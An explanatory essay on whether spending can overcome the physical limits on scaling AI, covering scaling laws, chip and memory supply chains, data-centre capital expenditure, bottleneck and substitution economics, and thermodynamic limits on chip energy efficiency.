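# Can money overcome the physical limits on AI scaling?

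## What scaling AI takes: compute, chips, electricity and money

Scaling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means improving it by using more compute, data and hardware. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. According to *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast by the research group Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and this growth is the main reason AI has improved. Epoch AI argues that better methods and data also matter, but largely because they let developers use more compute.

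Four technology companies alone expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on the machines and buildings that supply compute. Some writers argue that spending on this scale will run into limits of energy, chipmaking, thermodynamics and time that money cannot remove. Others expect scaling to continue for years. The disagreement is partly about physics and partly about supply chains, so it helps to know what an AI developer buys.

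### Training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and rules for combining them. Training sets those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the intelligence of modern AI mainly to this process and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for good answers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this is when a model learns to solve science problems and write code.

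Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A developer pays for a training run once, but every answer uses compute, so the cost of inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. Epoch AI expects a model to use roughly as much compute for inference over its lifetime as for training. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many attempts at each problem and learns from the results.

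As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) writes this as C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a single H100 at full speed would take about 190 years. Ten thousand of them would take about a week at full speed, but rather longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

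### The scaling law

Researchers judge pretraining by the model's prediction error, which they call loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all the text's tokens, and lower is better.

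Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as parameters, data or compute increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general version with a floor, which for compute is:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the compute, and L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. A is a constant fitted to measurements, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. The law holds only if parameters and training data grow together, because a model with too few parameters can't represent most of what more text adds, and extra parameters stay undertrained without enough data.

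In language models α is small, so even modest reductions in loss take much more compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites a published graph on which halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute. Leaving the floor aside, that corresponds to an α of about 0.05. Cutting the loss by 10% then takes about 8 times the compute. Each further 10% cut multiplies the compute by about 8 again, bringing the total to about 67 times the original amount after two cuts and about 540 times after three. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship", while granting that it has held over many orders of magnitude.

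This does not mean that AI must slow down. Loss measures how well a model predicts, not how well it performs tasks, and a small fall in loss can go with a large gain in what a model can do, though Raschka finds it striking how well the two still correlate. The law also summarizes experiments, and its slope differs between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local empirical model. For example, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed test set of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If compute had grown steadily and the curve had not changed, the yearly falls would have become smaller. Either compute jumped or better methods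 moved the curve. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against FLOP, but OpenAI's chart plots it against dates, so it cannot show which happened.

### Where a dollar of AI spending goes

The C in the formula counts arithmetic operations, which Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calls "logical compute". The silicon, electricity and money needed for a given C depend on the machinery that carries out those operations. Lu argues that diminishing returns in practice mean a growing physical burden, which stays manageable only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep becoming more efficient.

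Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, often on multi-year contracts. The cloud companies spend the money on equipment and buildings. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking equipment and the other 35% on data centres, according to the company's statement in Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*. Alphabet expects the servers to last about six years and the data centres seven to forty.

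Much of the server money goes to the company that designed the chip, usually Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design AI chips. All three rely on contract manufacturers to make their chips, mainly the Taiwanese company TSMC. The manufacturer builds many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, through thousands of process steps. The critical step is lithography, in which a machine shines light through a stencil to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which cost $300–400 million each. Dylan Patel, founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that lithography accounts for about 30% of the cost of an advanced processor.

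A processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so AI chips sit beside high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung make on wafers in their own factories. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one component. Other firms mount these components on circuit boards, build the boards into servers and wire the servers together so that thousands of chips can work on one model. The servers need a building with electricity, from the grid or from on-site turbines, and cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

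The price of an input in the AI supply chain is a poor guide to how much spending depends on it. Patel estimates that the EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Nvidia and the memory makers have taken wide profit margins, but according to Patel, ASML has never raised its prices by more than its machines improved.

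### What a gigawatt means and costs

The industry measures AI data centres in gigawatts, because sites use different chips but all of them draw power. A gigawatt of AI capacity means enough AI chips to draw one gigawatt when running, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The whole site needs more than that, because cooling uses power and some is lost in converting the current. Companies sometimes quote the figure for the whole site instead, which makes their announcements hard to compare. Newer chips also do more calculation with the same power, so a gigawatt doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of compute.

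Patel estimates that filling one gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin, the generation of chips that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026, takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory. (The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations and no longer measure any part of the chip.) Memory therefore takes nearly three times as many wafers as the processors and other logic chips combined.

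Building the gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion, and renting it costs $10–13 billion a year. These figures are consistent, since $50 billion spread over a five-year contract is $10 billion a year, before the owner's profit and running costs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At Patel's rents, a year of spending at that rate would pay for three to four gigawatts.

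### Capital expenditure in 2026

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power plants. Fitzgerald collects the October 2026 forecasts from the four largest spenders. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI.

| Company | Expected capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|
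| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |

The first four companies total $720–740 billion, and all five total as much as $828 billion. In the third quarter alone, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which uses a somewhat different count, shows the yearly total for the large cloud companies rising from $154 billion in 2023 to $777 billion in 2026.

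Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the $828 billion as spending on data centres, high-powered chips and other AI infrastructure, but the totals are for whole companies and include other spending. Amazon, which also runs warehouses, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. Meta's total includes the principal it repays on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases (Meta, 2026). In other respects the totals are too low. Meta has agreed to put up only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the rest, with payments starting in 2028 and 2029.

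A year's spending also does not translate directly into that year's capacity. At $50 billion a gigawatt, $730 billion would buy about 15 gigawatts, yet in March Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 in 2026. Smaller cloud companies account for part of the difference. Timing accounts for more of it, because companies paid for some of the 2026 capacity in 2025, and some of their 2026 spending is for capacity that will not run until 2027 or later. Patel reports that a large part of Google's budget goes to deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and to building data centres for 2027.

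### Three kinds of limit

The word "limit" covers several different obstacles in this debate, and money acts on them in different ways.

Fundamental limits are set by laws of nature, so no amount of spending can change them. For example, no signal travels faster than light. If a developer splits a training run between two data centres 3,000 kilometres apart, a result from one takes at least 10 milliseconds to reach the other. A single H100 chip can perform ten trillion operations in that time. Engineers can arrange the work so that the sites exchange results less often, but each result will still take at least 10 milliseconds to arrive.

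A capacity limit is the most that existing factories, grids and trained people can deliver in a given period. ASML can make about 70 EUV machines in 2026. Patel expects a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if ASML's suppliers expand aggressively. A chipmaker with unlimited funds could outbid a rival for one of the 70 machines and might help raise output some years later, but it could not add many to the 2026 total.

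Permission limits, which come from law, regulation or the need for local consent, can also stop a project that is physically possible and fully funded. In 2019 the Dutch government did not renew the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. ASML knew how to build the machine and had a buyer, but the machine stayed in Europe.

One delay can involve more than one of these. A finished data centre may have no power because turbine manufacturers have sold out, or because a county has refused consent for a transmission line. A developer who pays double for turbines still won't have consent for the line.

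## The argument that money moves bottlenecks without removing them

Writers who doubt that money can keep AI scaling generalize from cases like that one. A developer pays to solve one problem and meets another that money does not solve, or not soon enough. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Every physical input to AI has a limit.
2. Spending cannot raise that limit in the period that matters.
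3. Relieving a shortage of one input exposes a shortage of the next.
4. So physics, not money, sets the pace of AI.

These steps fit together less neatly than they seem to, because spending can expose the next shortage only if it relieves the current one. A consistent reading is that money increases the supply of some inputs until scaling is limited by one that suppliers can't expand. A single such input is enough for the argument to work, but its proponents have to identify it.

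The conclusion also goes further than the steps before it support. If turbine manufacturers are sold out for years ahead, they have reached a capacity limit, and no law of physics prevents them from building another factory. Much also depends on how long "the period that matters" is, since the supply of almost everything is fixed over three months but can change over ten years, with few exceptions.

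### Who makes the argument

The business site FourWeekMBA makes the claim most plainly, saying that AI companies run short of power, then chips, then cooling and then talent. Talent fits poorly in an argument about physical limits, since the number of trained engineers depends on schools, wages and visas.

The commentator David Shapiro gives a popular version of this argument in *Why AI is slowing down in 2026*. He says investors assume that AI companies can buy whatever they need, but that the money keeps meeting "walls that capital alone cannot breach". His examples include the laws of thermodynamics, the lead times on specialized equipment (the wait between ordering and delivery) and a grid that took decades to build. Only the laws of thermodynamics are a fundamental limit. Shapiro calls the worst shortages "thermodynamic in nature", but says he means power generation, grid capacity and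 getting electricity to the right place.

He also concedes that the shortage of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, largely ended when suppliers responded to high prices. He expects shortages of memory and packaging to ease within 18 to 24 months, and AI to accelerate again after 2028. This supports a delay of two or three years, which is a much weaker claim than the one about walls.

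*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025), which Qi He of Google wrote in a personal capacity, divides AI infrastructure into six layers, from the electricity grid through buildings, chips, networks and software to the finished service. It traces how a constraint in one layer affects the others. For example, the layout of the cooling system affects how often chips fail, and a congested network raises the cost of every token. Separate teams run these layers and measure their own parts, so one team's figures can improve without improving the whole system. The paper supports the idea that shortages are connected, but it does not establish that the whole system cannot expand.

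*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) covers the longest timescale. It models growing energy demand against the supply from all sources, first on Earth and then on the scale of a star and a galaxy, and includes waste heat disposal as a further limit. Demand can grow as long as supply can meet it. The model takes the growth rate of AI's demand as given and leaves out materials and the rest of industry, so it can help assess whether exponential growth must eventually end, but it can't predict whether a particular year, such as 2028, will be bad for investors.

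Toby Ord writes in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that more compute still brings steady gains, but that these gains require exponential growth in inputs, which cannot go on forever.

### Why linear progress might need exponential resources

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for methods that let large models run on less hardware, makes the strongest technical version of this argument. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that "linear progress needs exponential resources" in every field, including AI, meaning that each further improvement of the same size multiplies the resources required.

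The scaling law has roughly this shape, since each further 10% cut in loss multiplies the compute required. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, by Ord, gives two more examples. When OpenAI released its model o1, it published a chart on which the model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose in a nearly straight line. The compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. OpenAI also used about 70 times more compute to go from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for what users perceived each time as one clear step forward.

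Dettmers offers two reasons for the pattern. The physical reason is that resources have to come together in one place to produce a result, and because matter takes up space, larger amounts take longer to gather. The other reason is that most new ideas in a mature field refine older ones and add little to them, while two independent ideas can multiply each other's effect. He points to particle physics, where experiments cost billions of dollars and have mostly ruled theories out.

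The physical reason seems too weak to support the thesis by itself. If engineers pack a thousand times as much hardware into a cube at the same density, the distance across the cube grows tenfold. That penalty is real, but it grows as a power of the amount of hardware, not exponentially. The reason based on ideas is more persuasive as a description of mature fields, though it is hard to know in advance whether a field is mature. Since Dettmers wrote in December 2025, the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen faster, which would be surprising in a field that had used up its good ideas, unless a jump in compute explains it.

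The thesis alone does not imply a slowdown, because resources can also grow exponentially. According to Dettmers, the amount of GPU compute a dollar could buy used to grow exponentially. This cancelled out the exponential demands of scaling, so developers paid roughly linear costs for linear gains.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and its developer wants to quadruple the compute every year. If a dollar always buys the same amount of compute, a run will cost $1,024 billion after five years. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, it will cost about $190 billion. The cost would stay at $1 billion only if compute per dollar also quadrupled every year.

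Dettmers believes that GPUs have stopped improving in any way that matters and that scaling has one or two years left. Dan Fu replies in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) that developers badly underuse the chips they already have. The big cloud companies' capital expenditure rose fivefold from 2023 to 2026. This fits the view that companies must now spend more to get gains that better chips once provided, but rapid growth in customers could also explain it.

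Dettmers and Shapiro reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Shapiro argues that money can't buy the inputs in time. Dettmers accepts that they may well be for sale, but argues that each step of progress costs so much more than the last that further steps become infeasible. One reply to Dettmers is that each step may also be worth much more. Ord considers the returns to scaling very poor, but points out in *The Scaling Paradox* that profits may rise much faster than accuracy. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, developers can continue until something other than money stops them, and Ord names power, chip manufacturing and training data as possible limits.

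Others treat rising costs as something to manage, like Lu, who argues that further scaling depends on repeated gains in efficiency. Omid Sardari, in *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress*, compares AI to oil. Once the easy wells in Texas ran down, companies turned to offshore platforms, horizontal drilling and tar sands. Every barrel took more engineering, but buyers still wanted it. Sardari reads diminishing returns as a "pricing signal" and expects developers to spend more carefully instead of stopping. The comparison works only if customers value the next improvement more than it costs, and the next model, unlike a barrel of oil, has no known market price.

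### A bottleneck can move while output grows

The claim that money only shifts the bottleneck has a simple model behind it, in which output equals the smallest input. A Stanford course page applies it to AI: chips need memory to feed them, energy to run them and fast links to join them, so usable compute grows only as fast as the weakest link. With three inputs, each measured by the gigawatts of AI capacity it could support, the model is:

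capacity = min(chips, power, buildings)

Suppose a country has chips for 20 gigawatts, power for 15 and buildings for 18. It can run 15 gigawatts, and power is the bottleneck. Companies then spend heavily to raise power to 25. Capacity rises only to 18, because buildings become the bottleneck. The table shows the next two steps of this example.

| Step | Chips (GW) | Power (GW) | Buildings (GW) | Capacity (GW) | Bottleneck |
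|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 15 | 18 | 15 | power |
| More power | 20 | 25 | 18 | 18 | buildings |
| More buildings | 20 | 25 | 24 | 20 | chips |
| More chips | 30 | 25 | 24 | 24 | buildings |

Each purchase moved the bottleneck to another input, but capacity still grew by 60%. Some input is always the smallest in this model, whether or not capacity is growing, so a list of successive shortages is very weak evidence about growth. It is more useful to know how much capacity can grow before it reaches the next bottleneck, and what it would take to raise that limit.

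The model does show how companies can waste money. The first purchase added 10 gigawatts of power but only 3 gigawatts of capacity, so 7 gigawatts stood idle until more buildings went up. If the companies had known about the shortage of buildings, they would have bought 3 gigawatts of power and spent the rest on expanding everything together.

A more careful form of the argument is about growth rates. If the supply of chips and buildings grows by 40% a year and the supply of power by 10%, power eventually becomes the limiting input, and from then on capacity grows by 10% a year however much anyone spends on chips. Money can raise the long-run pace only by making the slowest-growing input grow faster.

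### When money only reallocates

Spending adds nothing to the total under some conditions, most clearly when the supply of a scarce input is fixed. Suppose the country in the example has 15 gigawatts of power and cannot get more this year, and two developers start with 8 and 7. If one doubles its bid and ends up with 10, the other is left with 5. The price rises and the owners of power plants get richer, but capacity is still 15 gigawatts. The supply of EUV machines is also nearly fixed within a single year.

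Spending on one input also doesn't help if all the limits bind at once. If chips, power and buildings are all at 15 gigawatts, companies have to expand all three together, and the one that takes longest delays the others. Good planning tends to produce this situation, since no company wants to pay for buildings that stand empty. Shortages of several inputs at once can therefore be a sign that an industry is matching them well, and don't prove that it has reached a ceiling.

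Whether money "only reallocates" also depends on whether one counts the supply for AI or for all uses. Shapiro reports that memory manufacturers moved production from consumer products to AI, where margins were higher. Analysts expected the average price of ordinary memory to rise by 50 to 55% in a single quarter, Samsung raised the price of one common module from $149 to $239, and Micron decided to close its consumer brand, Crucial. The shift gave data centres more memory and left less for buyers of phones and laptops. It even reduced total memory output, because high-bandwidth memory takes more wafer capacity for each bit it stores.

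The same thing can happen within the AI industry. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, explains that the largest developers can keep scaling for a while by taking a bigger share of the world's AI chips. It cites an estimate that any one AI company owns between 10% and 40% of the chips in data centres. Going from the bottom of that range to the top would give a company four times as many chips, even if no new chip factories were built. But the largest training runs have been growing at least fourfold a year, so this would provide only about one year's growth, and the company could not repeat it.

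### How far supply follows price

Supply is rarely completely fixed. Economists measure how it responds to price by the supply elasticity, the percentage by which supply rises over a stated period when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity e is constant, multiplying the price by k multiplies supply by k^e. With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling the price therefore raises supply by about 7%, since 2^0.1 is about 1.07. With an elasticity of 0.5 supply rises by 41%, and with an elasticity of 1 it doubles.

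When the elasticity of supply is low, a large increase in supply requires a much larger increase in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling supply takes four times the price. At 0.1, it would take 1,024 times the price, which no buyer will pay. In practice, money can't buy much more of such an input over the period in question, although no law of nature fixes its quantity.

Elasticity is higher over longer periods. In the first months of a shortage, a manufacturer can only run its existing plant harder, by adding shifts, postponing maintenance and discarding fewer faulty units. Within a year or two it can install more machines, if it has floor space and the machine makers aren't short of capacity too. A new chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Beyond that, suppliers' own suppliers can expand, universities can train more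 engineers, and inventors can find another way to do the job. The same input may therefore have an elasticity near zero over one year and above 1 over ten.

A manufacturer that expands during a boom may finish its factory just as demand falls, so it will build only if it expects high prices to last or if customers share the risk. Some suppliers, including ASML, do not raise prices much, so less of the extra money reaches ASML's own suppliers to pay for expansion. Buyers can make up for this with long contracts, or with deposits like those Google has paid on turbines.

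On this view, Shapiro's essay describes supplies that respond little to higher spending in the short run but more later. He expects the memory shortage to last until at least late 2027, with new factories opening between 2027 and 2030. By paying for those factories, companies are slowly overcoming what he calls a hard physical limit that nobody can buy their way through.

Optimists and pessimists often disagree because they have different deadlines in mind. Someone who thinks the next two years will decide which country or company leads in AI should care about how much supply can respond to higher prices in that time, and for many inputs the response is small. For someone asking how much AI the world will have in 2036, the same shortages are mostly a matter of cost.

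### Replacing a scarce input

The smallest-input model assumes that nothing can substitute for the scarce input. In practice, some substitution is usually possible, generally at a higher cost. A developer short of power can pay more for newer chips that do more calculation per watt. One that cannot get new chips can keep old ones running, which takes more power for the same work.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is a different quantity from the supply elasticity, which concerns a single input and its price. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write out the usual formula, known as the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs X and Z and output Y, it is:

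Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of X relative to Z. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so each needs the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = X^a · Z^(1−a). As σ approaches 0, substitution becomes impossible and the formula turns into the smallest-input model.

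If X and Z are complements, increasing X alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. With equal weights, Z held at 1 and σ equal to 0.5 (so ρ is −1), the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/X + 0.5). As X grows, 0.5/X shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2, so even an infinite amount of X can't more than double output. The table gives the result for other values of σ, again with equal weights and with both inputs and output starting at 1.

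| σ | Output if X doubles | Output if X rises 100-fold | Output if X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0.61 | 1.36 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no ceiling |

Whether σ is 0.5 or 2.58 hardly matters when X doubles, but it makes an enormous difference when X increases a hundredfold. When σ is just below 1, a small change in it moves the ceiling from 3 to 32. Experience with modest increases is therefore a poor guide to how much spending on one input can achieve.

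Researchers have mostly applied the formula to AI research, where the inputs are compute and researchers' labour, to ask whether AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that an input can become a bottleneck only to the extent that it complements the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a σ of 0.61 in its calibration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of 0.83), unlimited research labour on fixed compute would speed up progress at most about 30 times.

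Whitfill and Wu estimated σ instead of assuming it, using data on wages, staff numbers, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the labs bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the latest models. Those models had grown so much that each experiment had become more expensive, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

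Both estimates use 27 observations and assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. One estimate is above 1 and the other is below it, so they do not establish whether there is a ceiling. They also cover only research compute and staff, and σ might be quite different for electricity and chips.

The formula is also weak at predicting ceilings because it measures everything from today's mix of inputs. In a world with today's compute but only one AI researcher, the calculation that limits our world to 30 times its present pace would implausibly limit progress to 30 times that researcher's pace, no matter how many colleagues joined. A curve that fits small changes around the present may not hold for very large ones.

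In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) deal with part of this problem by separating tasks from the methods of doing them. Their model of production has many tasks with a σ below 1, so the scarcest task limits total output. They call such tasks weak links. But within each task, a machine can replace a worker completely once it becomes cheap enough. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor.

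They apply the model to American private business from 1950 to 2023. If firms had used ever-better machines only on the tasks already automated in 1950, 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. They identified the automated tasks by querying an AI research tool, a step they call heroic. Most of the growth came from changing the method at one weak link after another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that relieving a bottleneck achieves nothing.

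The same paper also gives pessimists some support, because its simulations show how a few hard-to-automate tasks can hold back an economy for decades while everything else improves. When Jones and Tonetti simulate AI as a continuation of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, because people still perform the remaining tasks and improve slowly. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, after the last weak links are gone.

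### What would confirm or refute the premises

Every input has a limit, but how much that matters depends on how close current use is to the limit. If the best chips already used no more than twice the minimum energy that physics permits for a calculation, the argument would be strong today. A thousandfold gap would weaken it, though perhaps not for long, since something that grows fourfold a year grows about a thousandfold in five years.

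Comparing an input's price and output over several years would test whether spending can raise a limit in time. If the price tripled while output hardly moved, that would confirm the premise that spending can't do so for that input, and if output caught up, that would refute it. The GPU shortage is evidence against the premise. EUV machines provide some support for it, because Patel expects their yearly output to grow by only about half by the end of the decade.

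The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that neither power nor chip production is likely to stop the largest models from scaling at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. It expects enough power for training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts, and considers it possible to train a model by 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. These forecasts cover only the largest models and rely partly on leading companies taking a larger share of the chips, but they are still direct evidence against the premise for the rest of this decade.

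Relieving bottlenecks would be futile if each new limit lay just above the last, so that total capacity stayed nearly flat. A series of shortages is not enough to show this, and Patel's estimate of American additions in 2026 suggests that capacity is not staying flat. The pessimists would have better evidence if companies spent much more in a year than before and added less capacity.

If physics rather than money determines how fast capacity grows, large differences in spending should have little effect on growth, and a fall in investment should hardly slow it. Forecasts that scaling will continue "if investment is sustained" assume that spending does matter. Money is itself one of the inputs, and it can be the one that limits growth. If investors in the country with 15 gigawatts of power will pay to run only 12, raising the power supply to 25 adds nothing.

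## Thermodynamic limits: energy per operation, moving data and removing heat

Physics sets a minimum for the energy a calculation uses, so we can measure how far today's chips are from that limit.

### The least energy a calculation can use

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information always releases heat. The least amount is:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

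The bound follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy never falls. Erasing a bit that could be either 0 or 1 reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2. The surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat.

Ordinary logic circuits constantly erase bits. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the gate keeps no record of which. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) puts the loss at up to one bit per gate per clock cycle.

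Running a chip very cold lowers the bound for the chip itself but does not lower the minimum total energy. A refrigerator has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, which takes at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves.

A chip's energy per operation is its power divided by its speed. The table gives this for the H100 and Rubin. The H100 figures come from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia, which began shipping the chip in 2026, and its power rating comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Shorter numbers are less precise but need less circuitry, so the same chip handles more of them.

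| Chip | Bits per number | Operations per second | Power | Energy per operation | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 700 W | 7.0 × 10⁻¹³ J | 240 million |
| Rubin | 16 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2,300 W | 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ J | 200 million |
| Rubin | 8 | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2,300 W | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ J | 46 million |
| Rubin | 4 | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 2,300 W | 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 23 million |

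Ordinary chips can't close most of the 23-million-fold gap to Landauer's bound. The bound is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, while a single FLOP uses many gates, each of which can erase a bit. The circuit also has to be reliable, and random thermal motion would keep flipping bits stored with only the minimum energy. Ho and colleagues think that reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times more.

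### How far conventional chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues estimated a more realistic ceiling for CMOS processors, the kind of transistor circuit in nearly all of today's computers. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic, because it uses the least energy of the formats that look practical for AI, and added up two costs. The first is the cost of switching transistors:

E(switching) = Q × N

Q is the heat from one switch, and N is the number of transistors that switch per operation. The estimate uses a minimum Q of between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, taken from earlier studies. Its range for N starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in a typical cycle, so N could be as low as 30. Real chips also need circuits to control the multipliers, so the range extends up to 3,000.

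The other cost is charging the wires that join the transistors:

E(wires) = C × L × N × V²

C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, meaning the charge it holds per volt. L is the average length of a wire, N is now the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but C has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007. Ho and colleagues allowed for C to fall by up to a factor of ten, for wires to shrink from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and for the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

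With every value at the middle of its range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule for the maximum efficiency. This is lower than the middle values suggest because in most draws one of the two energies was high and made up most of the total. At this limit, each operation uses about 70,000 times Landauer's bound for a single bit.

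To compare it with the H100, they assumed that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That left room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about fivefold in either direction, so the true figure could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

The squared relationship overstates the gain from using fewer bits, since Rubin is only about nine times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, rather than 16 times. Under the same ceiling, Rubin could still improve about 170-fold in 16-bit arithmetic and 310-fold in 4-bit, so four years of development after the H100 have achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

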